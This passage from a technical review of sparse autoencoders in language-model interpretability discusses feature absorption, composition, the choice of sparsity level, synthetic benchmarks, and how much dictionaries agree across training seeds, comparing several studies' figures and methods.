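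Finally, the encoder may be too simple. Theorem 2 doesn't restrict how the codes are computed, but a standard SAE computes them with one matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder can't find the best code for every sparse signal. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that it can remain even when the dictionary allows better codes.

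Nelson and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the encoder with a slower search algorithm without changing the dictionaries. For AbsTopK on synthetic data with random directions, the overlap between runs rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were mostly right and the encoders caused most of the disagreement. On Pythia, the same replacement lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. A better encoder is therefore unlikely to be enough to make SAEs agree on real activations, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining disagreement comes from the optimisation.

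## Experiments where the true features are known

Nobody knows the right dictionary for a language model's activations, so researchers also test SAEs on synthetic data. They choose the feature directions, randomly decide which features are active on each input and how strongly, and add up the active directions. They train the SAE only on these sums and can then compare its latents with the true features.

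*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two ways to compare latents with the true features. One pairs each latent with a true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The other finds the feature that correlates best with each latent and computes an F1 score, which is high if the latent fires on most inputs that have the feature and on few that don't.

### The arithmetic of composition

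If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, both active with strength 1, two separate latents represent a blue square with an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" latent points along the diagonal between them with an activation of √2, so its L0 is 1 and its L1 penalty is about 1.41. In Leask and colleagues' example with three colours and three shapes, this reduction requires nine combined latents instead of six separate ones. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to reduce, but a combined latent frees one of its k places for another feature.

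The number of latents needed for composition rises quickly. Twenty colours and twenty shapes take 40 latents separately but 400 as pairs, and adding twenty textures raises these counts to 60 and 8,000. Composition should therefore help mainly with common combinations, in dictionaries that have spare latents. It also works best when the features' strengths rise and fall together. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 2, the diagonal latent leaves a squared error of 0.5.

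Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for this effect in a toy model with two hidden dimensions. A commenter objected that the directions the researchers had labelled as the true features did not best describe the data. In one dataset, for example, the inputs filled a square evenly, and the main directions of a square are its diagonals, not its sides. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers accepted this criticism of another dataset and agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features there.

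### Absorption

Composition takes extra latents, but when one feature implies another, a dictionary can make a similar saving without any. Let $a_p$ be the direction of a parent feature such as "music" and $a_c$ that of a child such as "jazz", with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any number $\lambda$ (here unrelated to the sparsity weight in the loss),

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p),$$

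because the two terms with $\lambda$ cancel. So a dictionary can change the child's direction to $a_c - \lambda a_p$ and still reconstruct every input, as long as the parent latent's activation changes to compensate. Since jazz never occurs without music, this compensation is only necessary on inputs that have the parent feature anyway.

If $a_p = (1, 0)$, $a_c = (0, 1)$ and both activations are 1, the input is (1, 1). The table shows four ways to describe it. The L1 penalty is calculated after rescaling the child's direction to length 1.

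| λ | Parent latent's activation | Child latent's direction | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 2 | 2.62 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 1.62 |
| −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

With λ = 0.5, both latents fire on the same inputs as before, and only the child's direction changes. This is why Theorem 3 of Peng and colleagues covers when latents fire but not their exact directions. With λ = −1, the parent latent does not fire when the child does, so the "music" latent now fires on music except jazz, and the child latent represents both directions.

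Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption*. They prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as λ goes from 0 to −1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof overstates the decrease because it doesn't rescale the child's direction, but the penalty still falls over that whole range if the direction keeps length one.

Peng and colleagues allow only λ ≥ 0, because in their theory a child can be more strongly active than its parent. If the child has strength 2 and the parent has strength 1, λ = −1 would require a parent activation of −1, which an ordinary SAE cannot produce. Full absorption would then cause a reconstruction error, so the expected amount of absorption depends on how the strengths vary.

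Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1, active on 5% of inputs, occur only with feature 0, active on 25%. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but stopped firing when feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0. The latent for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of the two directions.

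When the parent's strength varied slightly, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at only 0.22, and it didn't fire at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A weaker form of absorption remained even when feature 1 occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting in a similar way, using a parent feature "pet" with two children, "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has only one latent for this family, that latent mixes all three directions and fires on every pet. If it has two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. Three latents can represent the parent and both children separately. Even then, the dictionary can lack a "pet" latent if k is too small, because the two combined latents describe any pet with a single active latent. Matryoshka SAEs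 and tree-structured SAEs, such as the one in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), are designed to keep the parent by building a hierarchy into the dictionary.

### First letters in a language model

The first letter of a word is close to a known feature in a real model, since anyone can check it. Chanin and colleagues studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while the model named the first letters of words. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter along one direction in activation space.

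One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" a latent for that word and its variants fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent.

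To measure how common this is, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's own latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because they did not count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the parent's direction.

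They consider ordinary feature splitting less of a problem than absorption. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the difference in terms of sets. After a split, the narrower latents together cover the broad latent's inputs with little overlap, whereas in absorption the parent latent misses some of the child's inputs. A researcher who finds both L latents can combine them, but the exceptions to an absorbed latent are hard to guess. The exceptions also depend on which child latents the dictionary contains, so two dictionaries could have "starts with S" latents with different exceptions.

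### The wrong number of active latents

Absorption requires a hierarchy, but if an SAE has too few active latents per input, much weaker correlations can distort its directions. Suppose two features often occur together and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE reconstructs the input (1, 1) with a squared error of 1. Tilting each direction 6 degrees towards the other lowers this error to 0.79 and raises the error on inputs with only one of the features from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless inputs with only one feature are more than about twenty times as common as inputs with both, and even then a smaller tilt would lower it.

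In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. They also tested this with five features, two of them active on average, where the first feature was correlated with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

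A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the wrong dictionary. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training recovered the true features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully recover them.

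Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix features have more similar decoder directions, and in the 50-feature test the proxy was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the proxy rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200. The latents also predict known concepts best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence they are too sparse.

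The proxy is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the right one, because one of the Gemma curves is almost flat over a wide range. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. In the first-letter study, latents for Gemma 2 2B matched letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below 200. The two studies used SAEs of different types and sizes, but the best L0 probably also depends on the feature.

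### A predicted boundary for families of features

Sparsity can also favor representing a whole family of features with one latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this happens in *HiPACE*. In their example, "fruit" is the parent of "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction the family shares, $r_i$ is the child's own direction at right angles to all the others, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ.

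Suppose $k$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$, which is a sparsity penalty again. One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$, but it leaves out the children's own directions, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The two options cost the same when $\lambda k = \lambda + \alpha^2 k$, or

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

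With three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at 0.375, and above it the parent latent is cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but it is nearly the opposite of what happened to "starts with S". There, the parent latent failed to activate on some tokens that start with S, while here the child latents disappear. If only one child is active, as in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, using the parent latent alone never gives a lower loss. A solution with one latent per child, each containing the parent's direction, is close to what Chanin and colleagues mean by absorption.

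In a synthetic test, the results matched the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings. But this test only compared the losses of the two options on random inputs, without training an SAE, so it mostly checks the algebra. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs, the SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside child latents.

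Zhang and colleagues' main test on a real model, Pythia-160M, failed. They had registered in advance that success required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted boundary and their measure of absorption across 50 families of nouns. They got +0.41, mostly because the families differed in size. They then developed a new measure, which compares how well decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children. They fixed its definition before applying it to new families, and found correlations of −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another.

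The second result is more credible because the measure was fixed in advance, but it only weakly supports the formula. The two layers use different versions of the measure, and the calculation uses the total number of children in the family instead of the number that are active. Once the analysis controls for that total, the predicted boundary varies mainly with $\alpha$. The correlations may therefore only show that children are more likely to have their own latents when they differ more from their parent.

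### Accurate reconstruction without the true features

Absorption and composition are errors in latents that already resemble features. In Plascencia's synthetic experiment, most latents didn't resemble features, and no SAE recovered the whole dictionary. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on average, and up to 128 parent–child pairs. A mathematical result for two features predicts that an SAE that finds the best possible codes will merge a parent and child into one latent. Plascencia found no merged latents in 200 fits, even when every feature belonged to a pair.

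Another 3,300 fits, with a faster training method and a wider range of settings, also produced no merging and no full recovery, but a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features. Training for twice as long raised the typical best cosine similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped more, but the share of features with a match above 0.95 rose only from 0.1% to 3.6%. Pairing features had little effect, but the design also made the paired children much rarer, so it can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of rarity.

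One likely reason for the failure is crowding. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in absolute value. With eight active features, these overlaps typically total about 0.5 along an inactive feature's direction, compared with a strength of 1 to 2 for an active feature. Among about 250 inactive features, several will look active by chance. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more features in 512 dimensions with the same number active, but they also used TopK instead of an L1 penalty, so crowding may not be the only cause.

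*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar failure with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, even though they had the correct dictionary size and L0. In one of the two versions of the data, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. The features in that version were therefore recoverable, and the other SAEs failed to find them because of their design or training.

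### How much carries over to language models

All these experiments use synthetic data made by adding up a few feature directions at a time. Researchers disagree about whether language models represent text this way, so an SAE that recovers synthetic features is not evidence that a language model has features of the same kind. If a model's activations contain multidimensional features, or properties that have no sharp boundaries between them, there may be no true L0 or parent direction to recover.

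The failures are more informative, because they occur even when the assumptions hold. Absorption has the best support, since Chanin and colleagues also observed it in real SAEs and tested its effect on the model's answers. The evidence that a low L0 does harm is indirect and comes from the proxy and from how well latents predict known concepts. It is much harder to check whether real SAEs resemble Plascencia's, because that would require knowing the true directions. His data have heavy superposition, whereas the main tests in *Sparse but Wrong* have none, because their features are at right angles. Nobody knows where a language model lies between these extremes.

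Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, try to narrow the gap between synthetic data and language models with a larger dataset that combines hierarchy, correlation and superposition. The standard version has 16,384 features. SAEs trained on it show several of the problems that researchers see with language models. For example, better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better latents, and changing L0 to reduce missed occurrences of a feature increases false alarms. These similarities make the dataset a more believable stand-in for a language model, though a generator with a different structure might produce the same problems.

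The benchmark also revealed a new failure in matching pursuit SAEs, which use a more powerful encoder. They improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features themselves. So when a better encoder improves reconstruction, the SAE's dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the true features.

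## Retraining the same autoencoder from different random seeds

Even without knowing a language model's true features, researchers can check whether separately trained SAEs find the same latents. They train several SAEs on one layer of one model, with the same text and settings, and change only the random seed. If the activations determined the dictionary, every run would learn the same latents, though possibly in a different order.

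Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this experiment on several language models and found that much of the dictionary changed with the seed. Their runs, like those in several later studies, all used the text in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a shared order probably makes runs easier to match. The published figures may therefore overstate how much of a dictionary would stay the same if the order changed too.

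### Pairing the latents of two runs

To compare two dictionaries, a researcher first has to match their latents. The simpler method matches each latent in run A to the latent in run B with the highest cosine similarity, so several latents in A can share the same match. The alternative is to match latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

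Suppose each run has two latents, with these cosine similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best-match comparison pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, so both count as matched at the usual threshold of 0.7. A one-to-one pairing must also use b₂. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ because this gives a total of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the other option. Only a₂ then passes the threshold.

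The choice between best-match comparison and the Hungarian algorithm matters little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods on their SAEs, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. But best-match comparison takes much less time and memory. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents, the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group.

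Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule than most. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, and count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities exceed 0.7. They chose this threshold from the data. Latents with the same partner in both pairings had an average similarity of 0.72, while those with different partners averaged 0.33, and the threshold excludes more than 99% of the latter. The similarities also form two clusters, one high and one low, so most latents have either a close counterpart or none.

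### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M with 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their latents. The blog post had reported 53% for the same layer, dictionary size and amount of text, and neither text explains the difference. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

More runs recover some of the missing latents, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fits the decline in unmatched latents levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run even after many more.

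Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, enough to estimate a reappearance probability for each latent. Their SAEs have 16,384 latents and k = 64, and they trained each one on a billion tokens of activations from a middle layer of GPT-2. For latent $i$ of a chosen run, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95},$$

where a match is any decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average is about 0.75, but few latents are close to that average. The distribution has one peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of latents reappear in at least 95% of runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% reappear in at most 5% of runs, which makes them unstable.

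The remaining 38% fall in between, so "stable" and "unstable" describe only the two ends of a range. A researcher can also learn little about any single latent from comparing two runs, because a latent that reappears in half of all runs will look shared or unshared depending on which second run is used.

### Averaging similarities instead of counting matches

A threshold throws away information, since it treats cosines of 0.69 and 0.10 alike. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose averaging the similarities of the pairs. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with directions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $a'_1,\dots,a'_n$,

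$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from order, length and sign. Ignoring the sign is lenient, because most SAEs allow only positive activations, and two latents with opposite directions then represent different things.

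To validate the measure, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They used the same formula to compare the dictionaries with one another and with the true features. The two scores rose together during training and ended close to each other. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features, and a ReLU SAE scored 0.63.

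The ReLU result is weaker than it looks because unrelated directions are often similar in eight dimensions. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.6. The test also put the ReLU SAE at a disadvantage, because it had too few latents to represent features that could be negative as well as positive. On a language model, the same calculation gives a chance level of only about 0.15 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, so a high score there indicates agreement beyond chance.

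Song and colleagues then trained seven types of SAE on a layer of Pythia-160M, using 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. TopK had the highest PW-MCC at 0.82, followed by BatchTopK at 0.77, while JumpReLU scored 0.49 and ReLU 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, TopK again came first, with 0.79. The paper's headline figure of about 0.80 comes from the two TopK results. For each type, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the figure shows what is attainable rather than what is typical.

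### What changes the amount of agreement

Agreement between seeds generally falls as k rises. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia-160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2. The sharpest drop is in Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, which used 8,192 latents and three seeds. They call a latent stable if it has a match in both other runs. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256.

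At k = 256, 69% of the latents were dead, and dead latents are unlikely to end up with the same direction in two runs. That explains only part of the drop, since only about 16% of the live latents were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold for each k did not eliminate the drop either. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents leaves fewer equivalent solutions for the SAE to learn. But when Song and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 640 on Gemma 2 2B, agreement was best at 80, not at the lowest value.

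Agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries get larger. The figures for Pythia and Llama suggest this, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed it by changing only the dictionary size on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, so more training on the same kind of data is unlikely to remove the disagreement.

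Layer depth has a less consistent effect. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, agreement between seeds was roughly constant through the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but this did not hold for some Pythia models.

Common latents tend to be more consistent across seeds than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired most often. This fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, in which an SAE learns the most common atoms first. Song and colleagues also found in synthetic data that SAEs give common features a disproportionately large share of latents. A group of features twice as common as another received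 about 2.6 times as many latents. But Paulo and Belrose found many unshared latents that fire more often than the average shared one.

The studies disagree most about the method of enforcing sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
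| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but reconstructs worst. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, falls between ReLU and TopK in both stability and reconstruction. The trade-off between the two is not strict, since JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents.

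Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement for ReLU than for TopK, and they mention earlier reports of over 90% shared latents for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. But Song and colleagues ranked TopK first and ReLU last. The most likely reason is that their ReLU SAEs had many dead latents, which were included in the average. Nobody has rerun the comparison on live latents alone, so it is unclear which ranking that would produce.

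Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima. The starting weights determine which one training reaches. TopK may make this worse, because a small change in the weights can abruptly change which latents are active. They also considered whether absorption could explain the disagreement. If "short" absorbs the direction for "starts with S" in one run and "snake" does in another, the two runs will have different latents for the same features. But absorption is more common in sparser SAEs, whereas agreement is lower when more latents are active, so it is probably not the main cause.

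### How much the unstable latents matter

Even if half the dictionary changed, it would matter little to SAE users if the changes were trivial. To test whether they were, Gerasimov and colleagues masked latents by setting their activations to zero. They then measured how much variance the reconstruction still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced the real activations.

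Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they reach high activations less often. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, masking the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction error only modestly, while masking the stable latents worsened both much more. The result held when they rescaled each masked reconstruction to its original length.

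This is expected if training reliably finds the latents that reduce the loss most, while the others depend on the random seed. The result is reassuring for anyone who uses an SAE to reconstruct activations, but less so for anyone who studies individual latents, because a latent for a rare but important topic may have almost no effect on average reconstruction or prediction error.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the latents that reappear most often. They pooled the latents of several runs, dropped any whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared. They used the 16,384 most frequent latents as the new SAE's starting dictionary and trained it for another 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE built from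 the least frequent latents did worse than one with random starting weights and the same short training.

So a stable dictionary can reconstruct well, even though ordinary training produces an unstable one. However, during the extra training, some of the pooled latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction a little.

### Predicting which latents will reappear

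Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether they could be predicted from a single run. They computed six statistics for each latent, such as how often it fires and how much the reconstruction error grows without it, and trained a simple classifier to separate stable latents from those with no match in any other run. They left out latents with a match in only some runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

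They scored the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing scores 0.5. At k = 64, all six statistics together scored 0.869, while firing frequency alone scored 0.610. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It scored 0.816, and latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear.

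Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to recur across runs more reliably than directions in crowded regions, but they found the opposite. They had reasoned that every run seemed bound to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region seemed to leave room for different choices. One possible explanation for the result is that regions become crowded because they hold concepts important enough that every run places many latents there.

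Crowding might also predict matches simply because both depend on how densely directions are packed. To check this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves every angle within it but destroys its correspondence with the first run's dictionary. No rotated pair reached a similarity of 0.7, so they labelled the latents with the highest similarities as "stable", keeping the same share as before. Crowding then predicted the labels no better than chance, with a score of about 0.501.

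The rotation alone cannot rule out that a latent in a crowded region matches the wrong neighbour, because it also moves the other run's crowded regions away from those of the first. A second test addresses this by comparing the tokens on which latents fired. Stable latents and their matches fired on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was slightly higher in the most crowded regions.

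The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, scoring close to classifiers trained directly on them. On GPT-2 it first scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies far more there than in Pythia. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics using GPT-2's averages and spread, the score rose to 0.772. Researchers could therefore screen latents for stability without retraining, though the evidence comes from TopK SAEs on small models.

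### Why 30%, 0.75 and 0.80 are compatible

The three best-known figures look like a dispute over how reproducible SAEs are, but they measure different things in different SAEs.

| Study | Result | What it measures | SAE | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 30% | Latents with the same partner by encoder and decoder, both above 0.7 | 131,000 latents | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer |
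| Paulo and Belrose | 42% | The same | 32,768 latents, 8 billion tokens | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer 6 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 0.75 | Average chance of a decoder match above 0.7 in another run | 16,384 latents, k = 64, 1 billion tokens | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.82 | Average similarity of one-to-one pairs | 16,384 latents, k = 20, 500 million tokens | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 |
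| Lim and colleagues | 64% | Latents with a decoder match above 0.7 in both other runs | 8,192 latents, k = 64, 1 billion tokens | Pythia-70M, residual stream, layer 3 |

(The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer of the model adds its output.)

An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that about 75% of latents have a match in any one other run, so it can be compared with the 30% and 42%, although those figures use a stricter matching rule. PW-MCC is the average similarity of paired latents, not the share that have a match. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, PW-MCC would be 0.77, although only 60% of latents had a match.

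How similar two SAEs appear can depend heavily on the measure used. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) applied several measures to the same ten pairs of SAEs on a very small language model. The average similarity of one-to-one pairs was 0.41, but only 1% of latents had a match above 0.7. Requiring the encoders to agree also lowers the share of latents that match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. In one set, about 50% of live latents had a decoder match, but only about 35% met a rule like Paulo and Belrose's.

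The settings account for more of the gap. The Llama SAEs have eight times as many latents as those of Song and colleagues or Gerasimov and colleagues, and agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries get larger. Song and colleagues also used a low k of 20, which they chose because it gave the highest agreement.

Jedryszek and Crook trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues, but fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with at least 64% in Lim and colleagues' runs at k = 64. Their dictionaries were only twice as large, and agreement stayed low at every k they tried, from 40 to 320. Training details that papers seldom discuss may therefore matter as much as the settings they report, so a reproducibility figure for SAEs means little without the full training procedure.

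### Attempts to raise agreement

Several groups have tried to make runs agree more, some by changing the training objective and others by changing the dictionary or the data. Archetypal SAEs tie each decoder direction to "archetypes" taken from the training data. Their original tests, on vision models, showed high stability, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to the starting weights, because all the compared runs began with the same decoder. The paper distinguishes stability (runs agree at the end of training) from stabilisation (runs with different starting points move closer together during training). Agreement is evidence about the data only if the runs started apart. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

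Ordered SAEs give the latents a fixed order, so that the first few alone must reconstruct the activations as well as they can, the next few improve on that, and so on. This means latents can't be shuffled freely, and training favors putting the most useful ones first in every run. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, report that ordered SAEs agree better across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. However, Matryoshka SAEs are a weak baseline, since they agreed much less than plain TopK SAEs in Song and colleagues' tests.

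The training text may also contribute to the disagreement between seeds. Researchers usually train SAEs on web text, some of which is unlike anything the model would write. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho and colleagues instead trained SAEs on text generated by the model itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho's finding that this improves agreement between seeds.

When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large encoder weights, the share of live latents that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the latents died. At k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents grew much less than their percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much the same effect, but they did not test this.

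*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best code for each input. Across four vision and language settings, its dictionaries agreed between seeds 17.6% better than the average of six types of SAE. Nelson and colleagues, whose iSAE also raises some measures of agreement, had found that adding a similar search after training made codes on Pythia agree less. Choi and colleagues use the search during training, where it can also change which directions the dictionary learns.

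### Agreement and uniqueness

Agreement between seeds is necessary for uniqueness, but disagreement is evidence against uniqueness only if the runs reconstruct the activations equally well. If one run has a clearly lower loss, the other may just have stopped at a poor local optimum, and there could still be a unique best dictionary that training rarely finds.

Agreement between runs is not sufficient to show that features are canonical, because every run shares the same architecture, loss and data, and usually the same k. A bias in any of these will affect all runs in the same way. For example, if the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S" in every run, the runs would agree on a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short". Setting k too low could have a similar effect because it makes SAEs mix correlated features, yet TopK SAEs tend to agree most when k is low. Song and colleagues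 warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may be a sign that k is too low.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control that partly addresses this worry. When they trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stable latents of the trained model must reflect something the model learned. But the control cannot detect a bias that arises only when the model has learned structure. Absorption is one such bias, because it requires features that imply one another.

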